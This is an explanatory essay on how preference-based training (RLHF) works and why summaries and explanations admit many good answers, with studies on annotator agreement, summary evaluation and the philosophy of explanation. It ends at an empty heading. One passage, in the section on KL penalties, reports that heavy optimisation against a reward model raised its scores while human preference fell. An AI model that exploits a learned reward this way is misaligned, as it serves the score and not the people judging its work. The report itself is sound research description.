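# Why summaries and explanations have no single correct form, and what that does to training on human feedback

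## How does human feedback train a language model, and what does it take for granted?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices and use them to train a second model that can score any answer. The language model then learns to write answers that score well. The method suits tasks where nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but people can tell a better one from a worse one.

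Unlike arithmetic, summarising has no single right answer. The sum 17 + 25 has one, which a short program can check, and if two people disagree about it, at least one of them has made a mistake. But a tenant's long letter to her landlord can be summarised in two sentences in more than one sound way. One summary may give the repair she wants and leave out the history of her complaint, while another does the reverse. Which is better depends on whether the reader has to fix the boiler or settle the dispute. A summary can still be wrong for every reader, for example if it says the landlord is complaining about the tenant. Among the sound summaries, though, there may be no single best one, and RLHF still gives each of them a score.

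### From a pair of answers to a trained model

Training begins with a base model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Such a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method (RLHF), gives an example in which a large base model from Meta was given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed the sentence with George W. Bush, then continued with calendar entries and a treaty on plant varieties. Developers therefore fine-tune the base model on questions paired with good answers, so that it learns to write replies, before they begin RLHF.

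The language model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts. Annotators, whom the developer pays to judge answers, choose between them, and their recorded choices are the preference data. The developer uses these data to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number for a whole answer. In the last step, the language model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. No person needs to read these new answers, because the reward model now stands in for the annotators.

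Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied these steps to Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Until then, developers had mostly trained summarisers to imitate summaries written by people. The team objected that imitation does not distinguish a serious error, such as an invented fact, from a trivial one, such as a different synonym. Their dataset held 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships, each with a short summary by its author. The team used these as reference summaries, the standard against which they compared the models. The models had to summarise a post in fewer than 48 tokens, and the team judged quality by how faithfully the summary conveyed the post to someone who could read only the summary.

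The annotators came from a freelancing platform and two labelling firms. Before comparing two summaries, each annotator wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean without having seen the post, to expose ambiguities. The annotator then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. The instructions listed essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style, with more weight on the earlier items, and stated that there were no "hard and fast rules for trading off different dimensions". The team collected 64,832 comparisons, most of them judged by only one annotator. The policy then generated about a million summaries for the reward model to score.

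Annotators preferred the RLHF models' summaries to the human-written references, which were Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. The smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), won 61% of its comparisons with the references, while a model ten times its size that had learned only by imitation won 43%. A larger RLHF model, with 6.7 billion parameters, did better still, partly because it wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Adjusted for length, its win rate was about 65%. These models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the references were of modest quality. When annotators scored summaries out of seven, only 23% of the references got full marks, compared with 45% of the larger RLHF model's summaries. The result is firm evidence that RLHF can produce summaries that annotators like better, but it doesn't show that each post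 had one ideal summary or that the model came closer to it.

### How choices become scores

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula named after two statisticians. It assumes that each answer has a positive "strength", and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If one writes each strength as the exponential of a score r and divides through, the formula becomes:

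P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give answer A a 50% probability of being chosen. A gap of about 1.0 in A's favour gives 73%, and a gap of about 2.9 gives 95%. For each recorded choice, the training algorithm adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores give to that choice. The loss is 0.31 if the answer the annotator chose already leads by 1.0, and 1.31 if it trails by 1.0. The larger loss leads to a stronger adjustment of the scores.

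The formula's predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 indicates quality only in comparison with another score. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by making the reference summaries average 0. The differences also add up, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 88% of the time. It can't represent circular preferences, where someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation that often works well, which seems fair as long as it is understood as an assumption about judges rather than a finding from the data.

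The policy cannot simply chase the highest score, because the reward model has seen only a narrow range of answers and its scores become unreliable outside that range. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the Reddit project the full reward for a summary y of a post x was:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

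Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the summary, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gave to it. The constant β, which the team set to 0.05, controls the strength of the penalty. A summary that is twenty times as probable under the policy as under the starting model would lose 0.05 × log 20, or about 0.15 points. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text that the reward model learned to judge and discourages it from collapsing onto a single way of writing. The team found that light optimisation improved the summaries. Much heavier optimisation moved the policy further from the starting model, and annotators liked the results less and less while the predicted preference stayed high. Eventually, higher scores from the reward model went with lower human preference.

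### Where preference rewards stand in 2026

RLHF is now one part of what developers call post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text. For mathematics and programming, developers often need no reward model of this kind. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes RLHF as serving subjective preferences such as helpfulness and harmlessness, while "verifiable rewards" come from known answers, tests that run the model's code, or programs that check a formal proof. Many developers use both on the same model. According to Lambert, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went through a long stage of training on checkable problems and a final stage that mixed checkable rewards with preference-based ones. Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about a million preference pairs and then on about ten thousand prompts with verifiable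 rewards. Some developers also score answers against rubrics that list explicit criteria. The makers of the leading commercial models do not publish their full training methods, and outsiders do not know how much of the preference data now comes from people and how much from AI models that judge in their place.

One answer can need both kinds of reward. If a seven-year-old asks why 17 + 25 makes 42, a program can confirm the 42, but it has no known answer for checking whether the explanation suits the child. For that part, the developer again needs a person to judge which explanation is better. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in preference data is often not correct in any absolute sense. The rater preferred it to the alternative, but both may have been right or both wrong.

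### Measuring agreement

The scores depend on people's choices, so it matters whether another person would have chosen the same way. The simplest measure of this is the agreement rate, the share of comparisons on which two annotators pick the same answer. Two annotators who guess will agree half the time, so the Reddit annotators' rate of 72% is a little under halfway between chance and full agreement.

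The rate at which two annotators agree differs from the preference rate in the Bradley–Terry formula. If 73% of annotators would choose A over B, two drawn at random will agree with probability 0.73² + 0.27², or about 61%. Individual annotators can therefore disagree often even when a fairly clear majority prefers one answer.

Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement rate for chance. It equals (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs of answers and agree on 75. If each picks the longer answer half the time, chance alone would produce 50 agreements, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.50. If each instead picks the longer answer 80 times, chance would produce 68 agreements (64 on the longer answer and 4 on the shorter), and kappa falls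 to 0.07 / 0.32, or about 0.22. The agreement rate is 75% in both cases, but in the second, a shared habit of picking the longer answer accounts for most of it. A low score on either measure can result from careless annotators or from careful ones with different priorities, and neither measure distinguishes the two.

### Three assumptions

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. They identify three assumptions in the standard procedure, namely that each person has a preference about the answer, that the annotation task captures that preference, and that aggregation recovers the true signal where annotators disagree. Aggregation here means any rule that merges several people's judgements into one label or score.

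People do not always have a preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave answers with little relation to each other. An annotator who sees two equally bland greetings must still click on one. In other cases people form a preference on the spot from whatever strikes them at the time, which is why a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. Someone who picks A in three contexts out of four still has a weak preference, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on it can be defensible.

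Whether the task captures the preference depends partly on how annotators interpret its wording. "Helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and each may be perfectly consistent. A related problem had arisen in an earlier project by some of the Reddit team, where annotators gave high marks to summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded with detailed instructions, paid training and regular feedback, and they kept only annotators who met a threshold for speed and for agreement with the researchers. This was sensible quality control, but it also meant that the target was the researchers' own idea of a good summary, as they openly said. Agreement among the annotators was partly a result of this training and selection.

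These doubts matter more for some comparisons than for others. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that many RLHF tasks plausibly meet the conditions, especially those where one answer is clearly better. Their own evidence comes from judgements of harm, which are more contested. In two datasets of human feedback, they found that for 18.6% of prompts, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. That is a large effect, but judgements of harm engage people's values more directly than summaries of Reddit posts usually do, so the figure should not be applied to summaries.

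The assumption about aggregation is harder to set aside for summaries. Stiennon and colleagues thought that deciding what makes a good summary was "fairly straightforward", and expected trouble with more complex objectives. But they also printed an example from their data that they had chosen because it was hard to judge. A woman planning her wedding writes that she dreads shopping for a dress, because her mother left when she was 14 and she may cry in front of her future mother-in-law. She is also having trouble with her bridesmaids. One summary mentions both the dress and the bridal party but adds that she is unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she never wrote. The other is accurate but leaves out most of the post, saying only that she expects to cry and offend her mother-in-law. Four annotators chose the broader summary and three chose the accurate one. Most pairs in the project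 went to a single annotator. If this one had, the training data would have recorded a preference for one summary without showing that annotators were almost evenly split.

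## Why can one text have many good summaries?

A summary has to be shorter than its source, so the writer must leave something out. Hardy, Narayan and Vlachos point out in *HIGHRES* (2019) that a text can have several equally good summaries because its important content does not all fit in the space allowed. The writer can also word the chosen content in many ways. In *Examining the consensus between human summaries* (2003), Van Halteren and Teufel treat selection and wording as separate tasks and hold that neither has a single best result.

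### Choosing for different readers

Suppose a report on a drug trial contains five facts and a summary has room for two. Three people will read the summary: a patient, a hospital budget officer and a scientist reviewing the trial. The table shows how much each fact matters to each of them, on an invented scale from 1 to 5.

| Fact | Patient | Budget officer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug shortened hospital stays | 5 | 4 | 3 |
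| The drug had side effects | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| The trial had 300 participants | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| The drug's maker funded the trial | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| The drug's price | 3 | 5 | 1 |

If a summary's value to a reader is the sum of the weights that reader gives to its two facts, each reader has a different favourite among the ten possible pairs. P is best for the patient, O for the budget officer and R for the reviewer.

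| Summary | Patient | Budget officer | Reviewer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: hospital stays, side effects | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| O: hospital stays, price | 8 | 9 | 4 | 21 |
| R: participants, funding | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |

O has the highest total of the ten pairs, which is a reason to choose it if everyone must read the same summary. But it scores only 4 of a possible 9 points for the reviewer, and it leaves out both facts she would use to decide how much to trust the result.

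The total also depends on the audience. Adding a second reviewer makes hospital stays and participants the highest-scoring pair, with 28 points against 25 for O. Someone who wanted to leave no reader badly served would choose that pair even for the original three readers, since it gives them 6, 6 and 8 points. A vote between P, O and R would also depend on the mix of voters. The weights do not determine which of these rules is right, and all of the summaries are accurate.

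Researchers on summarisation have long argued that a summary's quality depends on its readers. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, held that developers had to consider a summary's input, purpose and output before they could produce it or evaluate it properly. *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?* (2020) sets out her factors in a table, where purpose covers the audience and the use. A reader may use a summary to replace the source, preview it, find it again or recall it after reading. Someone who will never open the trial report needs the result in the summary, while someone deciding whether to open it may only need to know what kind of trial it was. Sparck Jones called a situation "tied" when the writer knows who will use the summary, when and for what, and "floating" when the writer does not. The Reddit annotators' situation was partly floating, because they knew that the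 summary had to serve someone who could not read the post, but not what that person wanted from it.

A request for a summary often doesn't say what the reader needs. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, give the example of a paper on mRNA vaccines. A biomedical researcher may want the methods and statistics, while a family doctor may want to know the clinical implications and which patients should not have the vaccine. Both might type the same short query. Cachola and colleagues therefore add a description of the reader's role and expertise to each query, and they expect people with different backgrounds to disagree about the same summary. They say that agreement between such people would suggest a flaw in their test. That seems too strong, since a researcher and a doctor should both reject a summary with an invented result.

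### How much do people's selections overlap?

Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, measured how often people choose the same content when they aren't told who the reader is. Five annotators summarised what they considered most important in each of 100 news articles, which averaged 16.6 sentences, and highlighted the sentences they had relied on. All five agreed on an average of 0.028 sentences per article, or about three sentences across all 100 articles. At least three of the five agreed on an average of 0.627 sentences per article. Together, they highlighted an average of 5.4 sentences per article, about a third of the text.

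These figures overstate how much people disagreed. The published counts imply that each annotator highlighted only about 1.6 sentences per article, so even perfect agreement would have produced no more than 1.6 shared sentences. If the annotators had picked that many sentences at random, at least three of them would have agreed on only about 0.13 sentences per article, roughly a fifth of the actual figure. Some of the agreement beyond chance probably comes from the journalistic convention of putting important content early. In a separate test on news articles, Kryściński and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the content annotators selected as important was in the first third of the article. Legal documents and personal letters have no such convention to guide the choice.

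The team then repeated the task but gave the summaries a purpose, which was to answer three questions about each article. The average number of sentences on which all five annotators agreed rose from 0.028 to 0.251, and the number on which at least three agreed rose from 0.627 to 1.392.

One of the articles reported that Sotheby's had failed to sell the blue letters that once stood above Yankee Stadium. The questions were about when the auction took place, who owned the letters and when they were installed. Two annotators who had these questions wrote very similar summaries. Both gave the day of the auction, named former player Reggie Jackson as the owner, and said the letters had been at the stadium from 1976 to 2008. One wrote of "glowing letters" and the other of "lights", but a reader would learn much the same from either. Two annotators without the questions both reported the failed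 sale but then chose different details. One added that Jackson was surprised and that other items, including Mets memorabilia, were also up for auction. The other gave the dates, the number of letters and the minimum estimate of $300,000.

The questions removed much of the variation in content, but all five annotators still agreed on only about one sentence in every four articles. This may be partly because agreement was counted by sentence. News articles often repeat a fact, as the Yankee Stadium article does with the failed sale, which appears at least twice. Two people who choose the same fact can therefore highlight different sentences and be counted as disagreeing.

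Van Halteren and Teufel had already tried a finer unit they called a factoid. They broke the sentence "The police have arrested a white Dutch man" into five factoids: someone arrested a suspect, the police did it, and the suspect was white, Dutch and male. Different wordings can then partly overlap. "Was murdered" and "was shot dead" share an attack and a death, but only "shot dead" includes the gun.

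Forty Dutch students and ten researchers each summarized the same BBC report of about 600 words on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. All had the same instruction to write a general summary of about 100 words. Each summary contained between 32 and 55 factoids (individual pieces of information), and the fifty summaries together contained 256 different factoids. Only three factoids appeared in every summary, and together they amount to "Fortuyn was murdered."

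Beyond this tiny core, agreement declined gradually. Nineteen factoids appeared in at least half of the summaries, enough for a 47-word text about the shooting, the election campaign, earlier threats and the arrest. To fill a summary of about 100 words, van Halteren and Teufel had to include every factoid found in at least 30% of the summaries. So the writers shared some sense of what mattered most, but not enough to determine a whole summary.

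They also looked for groups of writers who approached the text from a shared point of view, and found no clear ones. People can evidently make different selections even when they have the same brief and no obvious difference of purpose, unlike in the drug-trial example, where all the disagreement comes from three readers' distinct needs. But the evidence is limited to one news report, and most of the writers were students working in a second language. Clear groups might well appear with a text that matters to people in sharply different ways.

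### Comparing summaries with human ones

Researchers have usually tested summarisation models by comparing their output with a reference summary. If a text has many good summaries, this penalises a model for making a sound selection that differs from the reference writer's. Van Halteren and Teufel found that the choice of reference could greatly change how summaries ranked. They ranked their fifty summaries by factoid overlap with one of them, and then by overlap with another. The correlation between two such rankings averaged 0.20, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and for some pairs of references it was negative. They estimated that a fairly stable ranking would need a standard built from 30 to 40 human summaries. In a follow-up, *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis* (2004), they found that people could identify factoids very consistently, and proposed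 a weighted factoid score.

The pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced in 2004, also combines several human summaries. Annotators divide the summaries into content units, each roughly one fact, however it is worded. A unit's weight is the number of human summaries that contain it. The pyramid has the few units that many writers included at the top and the many that only one writer included at the base. To score a new summary, annotators find its units, add up their weights, and divide by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units. *The Pyramid Method*, a later and fuller article by Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, starts from the observation that summaries with different content can be equally good and informative.

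If P, O and R were the three human summaries, hospital stays would have a weight of 2, because P and O both include that fact, and the other four facts would each have a weight of 1. The highest possible sum for two facts would then be 3. A new summary with the same facts as P or O would score 3/3, so the method allows for more than one perfect summary. A new summary with the same facts as R would score only 2/3, although R is the reviewer's best option. This is because the weights measure how many of the summary writers included a fact, and only one of the three wrote with a reviewer's interests in mind.

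The method is also expensive because, as Hardy and colleagues note, it needs expert annotation for every new summary. They proposed having several people highlight what they consider important in the source, each within a word limit equal to the length of the expected summary. Judges can then rate any number of summaries against the highlighted source, where the passages that most people highlighted appear in the darkest colours. Judges who saw the highlights agreed with one another more than judges who saw the source without them.

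Most researchers went on using automatic comparisons. The most common is ROUGE, which measures how many words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference. Casola and colleagues (2025), in *References Matter*, found it in 79% of the summarisation papers they surveyed from major conferences in 2023 and 2024. They also scored human summaries against other human summaries of the same text, using ROUGE-L, a version based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. On a scale from 0 to 100, the averages for three collections were 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9. A good summary is therefore likely to get a low score when compared with other people's good summaries.

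Some of the low word overlap comes from people putting the same content in different words, but Casola and colleagues also compared the summaries' meanings and found considerable variation. *TR-EduVSum* (2026), a study of human summaries of Turkish educational videos, also suggests that summaries vary in meaning. It used a language model to represent each summary's meaning as a list of numbers, then measured how close the summaries of each video were. The average similarity ranged from about 0.49 to 0.77 across videos, where identical texts would score 1. These numbers are only suggestive, because the scale has no natural point at which two summaries count as having the same content. The factoid counts are better evidence that people select different facts.

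The choice of reference can also change which model appears to be better. Casola and colleagues drew one human summary at random for each text, ranked the models against this set, and repeated the draw 100 times. On a collection of 100 news articles with 20 models, two such rankings by ROUGE-L put about 81% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The figure was about 69% for BLEU, an older measure of word overlap from machine translation, and 93% for BLEURT, which uses a language model trained on human ratings. These percentages are converted from the correlations that the team published. On a more varied collection of 48 texts in twelve genres, the figure for ROUGE-L was about two thirds, but this is a rough estimate because there were only four models to rank.

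The results were more encouraging in a third collection, which held 489 news documents with summaries of at most 75 characters, about the length of a headline. The human summaries there had the lowest average ROUGE-L scores against one another, yet the ranking of the four models by ROUGE-L hardly ever changed. Casola and colleagues suggest that the short length may be responsible. Another likely reason is that the effects of individual references partly cancel out when scores are averaged over several hundred documents. Averaging can help identify which model is better overall, but it can't help an RLHF annotator decide which of two summaries of a single text is better.

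Automatic judges that don't need a reference have not solved the problem either. Cachola and colleagues recruited 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and undergraduates, who asked questions from their own work. For each question, the volunteers compared four summaries of the same retrieved research abstracts, two of which the models had tailored to the reader's background. Both the word-overlap measures and the language-model judges agreed poorly with the volunteers' choices. The sample is small, but unlike in most earlier studies, the people judging the summaries were the ones who needed them.

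### No single right answer, but many wrong ones

A text can have many good summaries and still have bad ones. A summary of the drug trial that said hospital stays got longer would mislead the patient, the budget officer and the reviewer alike, and so would one that turned 300 participants into 3,000. The *acceptable set* for a prompt consists of all the answers that are free of serious error and serve some reasonable reader or purpose well. When we say that a prompt has no single right answer, we mean that its acceptable set has more than one member, though some answers still fall outside it.

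Accurate summaries can sometimes be ranked without favoring one reader over another. Suppose a summary covers side effects and funding. Replacing the side effects with hospital stays would keep the patient's score at 7 points, while raising the budget officer's from 2 to 5 and the reviewer's from 6 to 7, so no reader would have a reason to object. Reasonable readers start to disagree when an improvement for one is a loss for another, as in the choice between P, O and R.

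Models sometimes write summaries that are wrong for every reader. Kryściński and colleagues checked 200 model-written summaries by hand and found factual inconsistencies in 60 of them (30%). One summary described a teacher who had tackled a 16-year-old gunman as the person who opened fire. Those models date from before 2020, and newer ones make such errors less often but still make them. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by older and newer models. About 6% of the sentences by GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, were unfaithful to the source. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 30%, because it is a share of sentences rather than of whole summaries. The summaries averaged about five sentences, and one unfaithful sentence is enough to make a summary unfaithful.

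Ding and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unfaithful sentence. A sentence is "Contradicting" if the source implies that it is false. For example, one summary described a fight as Conor McGregor's eighth defence of a title, but in the source his opponent, José Aldo, was defending it. A sentence is "Fabricated" if the source neither implies nor contradicts it and outside knowledge does not support it.

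People make these mistakes too. Of the 256 factoids in the Fortuyn summaries, 87 were not in the BBC report. Some were false, such as the claim that the police arrested the suspect at the scene. Others were true but came from somewhere else, such as that the suspect had made no statement. Human summaries therefore differ partly because some contain errors, so measuring how much they differ overstates the number of good options.

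True additions are harder to classify. One source text reported that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had become the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963 and had collected his sixth in 1986. A model's summary said he had won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who follow golf will know that the winner receives a green jacket and will see nothing wrong, but the source, as quoted, does not explain this. Ding and colleagues call such a sentence "Out-Dependent", meaning that it follows from the source only when combined with outside knowledge. On average, about 9% of the models' sentences were Out-Dependent. They label a sentence "Ambiguous" if it has two readings and the source supports only one.

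Whether an Out-Dependent sentence is a fault depends on the purpose of the summary. A golf fan may welcome the reference to the Masters, while a lawyer summarising a witness statement should include only what the witness said. It is therefore sometimes unclear which summaries are acceptable. Instructions to annotators can change which ones are by specifying how much outside knowledge a summary may use, but they can't correct a false claim, such as the claim that McGregor is the defending champion.

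An annotator may reject a summary because it contains an invented detail, as one of the wedding-dress summaries did, or because it would suit a different reader better. Both rejections look the same in preference data.

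## Why can one question have many good explanations?

An explanation, like a summary, has to leave out most of what is true. But someone writing a summary has a text to work from, whereas the wording of a question may leave it unclear what is being asked. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen built a theory of explanation on this point in *The Scientific Image* (1980).

### One sentence, several questions

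The meaning of "Why did Adam eat the apple?" depends on which word the speaker stresses. A speaker who stresses "Adam" is asking why he, and not Eve or the serpent, ate it. One who stresses "apple" is asking why he didn't eat a pear, and one who stresses "eat" is asking why he didn't hand the apple back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer to the question about eating but a poor answer to the question about the apple, because a pear would have fed him too.

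Van Fraassen represents a why-question as a set of three things:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

P is the topic, the fact that needs explaining. X is the contrast class, which contains P and the alternatives that did not happen. R is the relevance relation, the kind of reason the questioner wants. A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Someone who gives this answer claims that P is true, the other members of X are false, A is true, and A is a reason of the kind R requires.

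The relevance relation can change while the topic stays the same. In one of van Fraassen's examples, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The reply is true but would usually be impudent, because the father wants to know whether they are expecting visitors. But if the two are rewiring the house and the father fears a short circuit, the same reply gives him the information he needs.

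Sometimes the contrast class determines whether a question has an answer. Suppose a mother asks why her eldest son has paresis, a disease that develops in some people with untreated syphilis. His untreated syphilis explains why he has paresis and his healthy brothers don't. But it doesn't explain why he, rather than the other members of his country club, has paresis, because they have all had untreated syphilis too. Van Fraassen holds that the mother's question has no answer if she is making this second comparison.

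He also proposed, with less confidence, grading an answer by how probable it is in itself, how strongly it favours the topic over its alternatives, and how well it compares with other available answers. Suppose we think Adam was equally likely to eat the apple or refuse it, and learning that he was hungry raises the chance that he ate it to 90%. His hunger strongly favours eating over refusing. But if he was equally likely to pick an apple, a pear or a fig, and each still has a one-in-three chance once we know he was hungry, the fact that he was hungry doesn't explain his choice of fruit.

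Anyone who asks why Adam ate the apple already knows that he did, so for them the probability that he ate it is already 100%, and no answer can raise it. Van Fraassen gets around this by judging answers against only part of what the questioner knows. Which part depends on the context, and he admits that neither he nor his predecessors could say much about how.

### Is there one complete explanation?

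All these answers might still be parts of one long answer. Peter Railton (1981), in *Probability, explanation, and information*, gave the best-known version of this idea, the "ideal explanatory text". For any event, this text would set out every cause that led to it, the laws connecting them and the mechanisms at work, at every level of detail. Nobody would ever write out the whole text, and Railton thought it was enough that scientists could in principle fill in any part they wanted. A statement is explanatory to the extent that it reduces the listener's uncertainty about what the text contains, so explanations can be more or less informative without being complete.

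Van Fraassen's book includes a good test case from another philosopher, Norwood Russell Hanson. A person dies in a road accident. A doctor gives the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defective brake, and a town planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. On Railton's view, each answer is a different part of the same explanatory text.

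Van Fraassen thought such answers could not simply be added together, because the planner takes the faulty brakes as given and considers what would have happened without the shrubs, while the builder takes the shrubs as given and considers better brakes. Railton can fairly easily reply that the ideal text can record both facts, that better brakes would have prevented the death and that a clear view of the road would have too. Van Fraassen's other argument is harder to dismiss. An omniscient being, he says, would have all the information needed to answer any question about the accident, but that information would not be an explanation until someone wanted to know something in particular, just as nobody is a neighbour except in relation to someone else.

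The dispute matters less to someone who has to explain the accident. Wesley Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, favoured Railton's view and hoped it could reconcile the two camps. He accepted that the part of the text worth telling depends on the listener's interests and background knowledge, and that the right depth depends on how much the listener can take in. Elisabeth Lloyd and Carl Anderson went further in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (1993). They argued that an account built on the ideal text describes the same practice as van Fraassen's, because the same requests for explanation are legitimate and the same explanations are good under both. If they are right, knowing that a complete explanation exists doesn't help someone compare two explanations of the accident, since neither is complete and the ideal text contains no ranking of its passages.

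### What stops anything from explaining anything?

If the questioner's interests determine what is relevant, it may seem that any answer could count as an explanation for someone. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon (1987) raised this objection in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*, because van Fraassen's formal definition puts no limit on the relevance relation R. They imagined someone asking why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day of that year, with "astral influence" as the relevance relation. Under the definition, a true description of the sky at Kennedy's birth answers the question.

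This astrological answer does worryingly well by van Fraassen's standards. Astronomical records make its description of the stars practically certain. An astrologer who already knows the date of death can devise a theory on which the stars made death more likely on that day than on any other. If the questioner wants an astrological reason, no rival answer will do better. Kitcher and Salmon showed that without some restriction on the relevance relation R, almost any truth could explain almost any other.

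The answer to Kitcher and Salmon is that a factor must be objectively relevant before anyone's interests can make it the one to mention. Van Fraassen had said this a few pages before his formal definition: "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". Lloyd and Anderson therefore think the objection misreads him. Astrology is not an accepted scientific theory, so he too would reject the question about Kennedy when someone asks it as a scientific one. Renato Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, likewise argues that the objection misunderstands the role of context. This defence works for the book as a whole, but Kitcher and Salmon were right that the formal definition omits the restriction.

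Philosophers still disagree about what makes a factor objectively relevant. Salmon wanted real causes and mechanisms, and would exclude the stars because they appear nowhere in the ideal text about Kennedy's death. Lloyd and Anderson reply that people can find out what is objectively relevant only through their best current theories. Both sides reject the astrological answer, whoever asks, and both accept the answers of the doctor, the barrister, the carriage-builder and the planner. Objective relevance rules out fewer answers where there is less settled theory. Historians who disagree about why Hitler invaded Russia, for example, may disagree about which kinds of cause matter as well as which to emphasise.

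### What the reader already knows

The philosopher James Woodward's influential account implies that a better-worded question would largely remove the remaining choice among explanations. According to *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025), he holds that context only helps to identify the contrast class, and that once this is identified, an explanation's quality doesn't depend on who is speaking to whom. The paper objects that philosophers have been slow to use what psychologists know about explanation.

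Peter Achinstein, whose theory Salmon also discusses, gave the audience a larger role. He distinguished a correct explanation from a good one, since a correct explanation can be useless to people without the background to follow it. On his account, a way of explaining something suits an audience if they do not already understand it in that way, some answer would enable them to, they are interested, and the understanding would be valuable to them. A university lecture on why the sky is blue may not suit a child, who could not follow any answer at that level, or a physicist, who already understands the matter that way, even though both mean the same thing by the question.

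Research on teaching supports Achinstein's emphasis on what people already know. In *The Expertise Reversal Effect*, Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues (2003) reviewed a series of experiments and found that guidance that helps beginners can hinder more experienced learners. In one case, electrical trainees studied wiring diagrams with or without written explanations built into them. Beginners learned more with the explanations, but once they had gained experience, they learned more from the diagrams alone.

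Kalyuga and colleagues attribute the reversal to the limits of working memory, which can hold only a few new items at a time. A beginner looking at a circuit has to work out what every part does, and the text saves some of that effort. An experienced trainee recognises the circuit as a familiar pattern, so reading the text and matching it against what they know takes up attention without adding anything.

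A more recent meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues (2025), *A cornerstone of adaptivity*, pooled dozens of such studies. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more assistance, by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread), which would move an average learner above roughly 69% of the group. Learners with more prior knowledge did worse with more assistance, by a little over 0.4 of a standard deviation.

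If half of an audience gains 0.5 and the other half loses 0.4, the average gain is only 0.05. A researcher who tested the two explanations on everyone together might conclude that the choice between them hardly mattered, although it mattered a good deal to nearly everyone. The studies are limited evidence about written answers, because they covered many kinds of assistance, including worked examples and hints, and their "experts" were often just students who knew more than the others. But they measured what people learned, so differences in taste can't explain the reversal.

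### Judging an explanation for someone else

An annotator comparing two explanations is often not the person who needs one. If a child asks why the sky is blue, the annotator will probably be an adult who half remembers the answer. An explanation that spells out every step may bore the adult, while one that skips a step may seem clear because the adult fills the gap without noticing.

Hiring experts helps with factual errors but can widen this gap. Xu, Song and colleagues, in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), asked specialists in seven fields to choose between pairs of paragraph-length answers and explain their choices. The questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. People wrote some of the answers, and language models that are long out of date wrote the others, so the experts' reasons are more useful today than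 the study's evidence of how well models explain things.

The experts cared about whether an answer was complete and easy to understand, as well as whether it was accurate. Some of the qualities they valued conflicted, most obviously completeness and conciseness. Xu and colleagues concluded that an overall quality score is not meaningful and recommended measuring particular qualities separately. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a person who needs an explanation can sensibly prefer one answer overall. They know whether the extra detail is worth the extra reading. An expert judging for an unknown reader has to guess, so the expert's overall choice depends on that guess as well as on the quality of the answers.

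One remedy is to let the people who asked the questions judge the answers, as Cachola and colleagues did with research summaries. The annotator and the reader are then the same person, but the method still relies on readers to know which answer served them best.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

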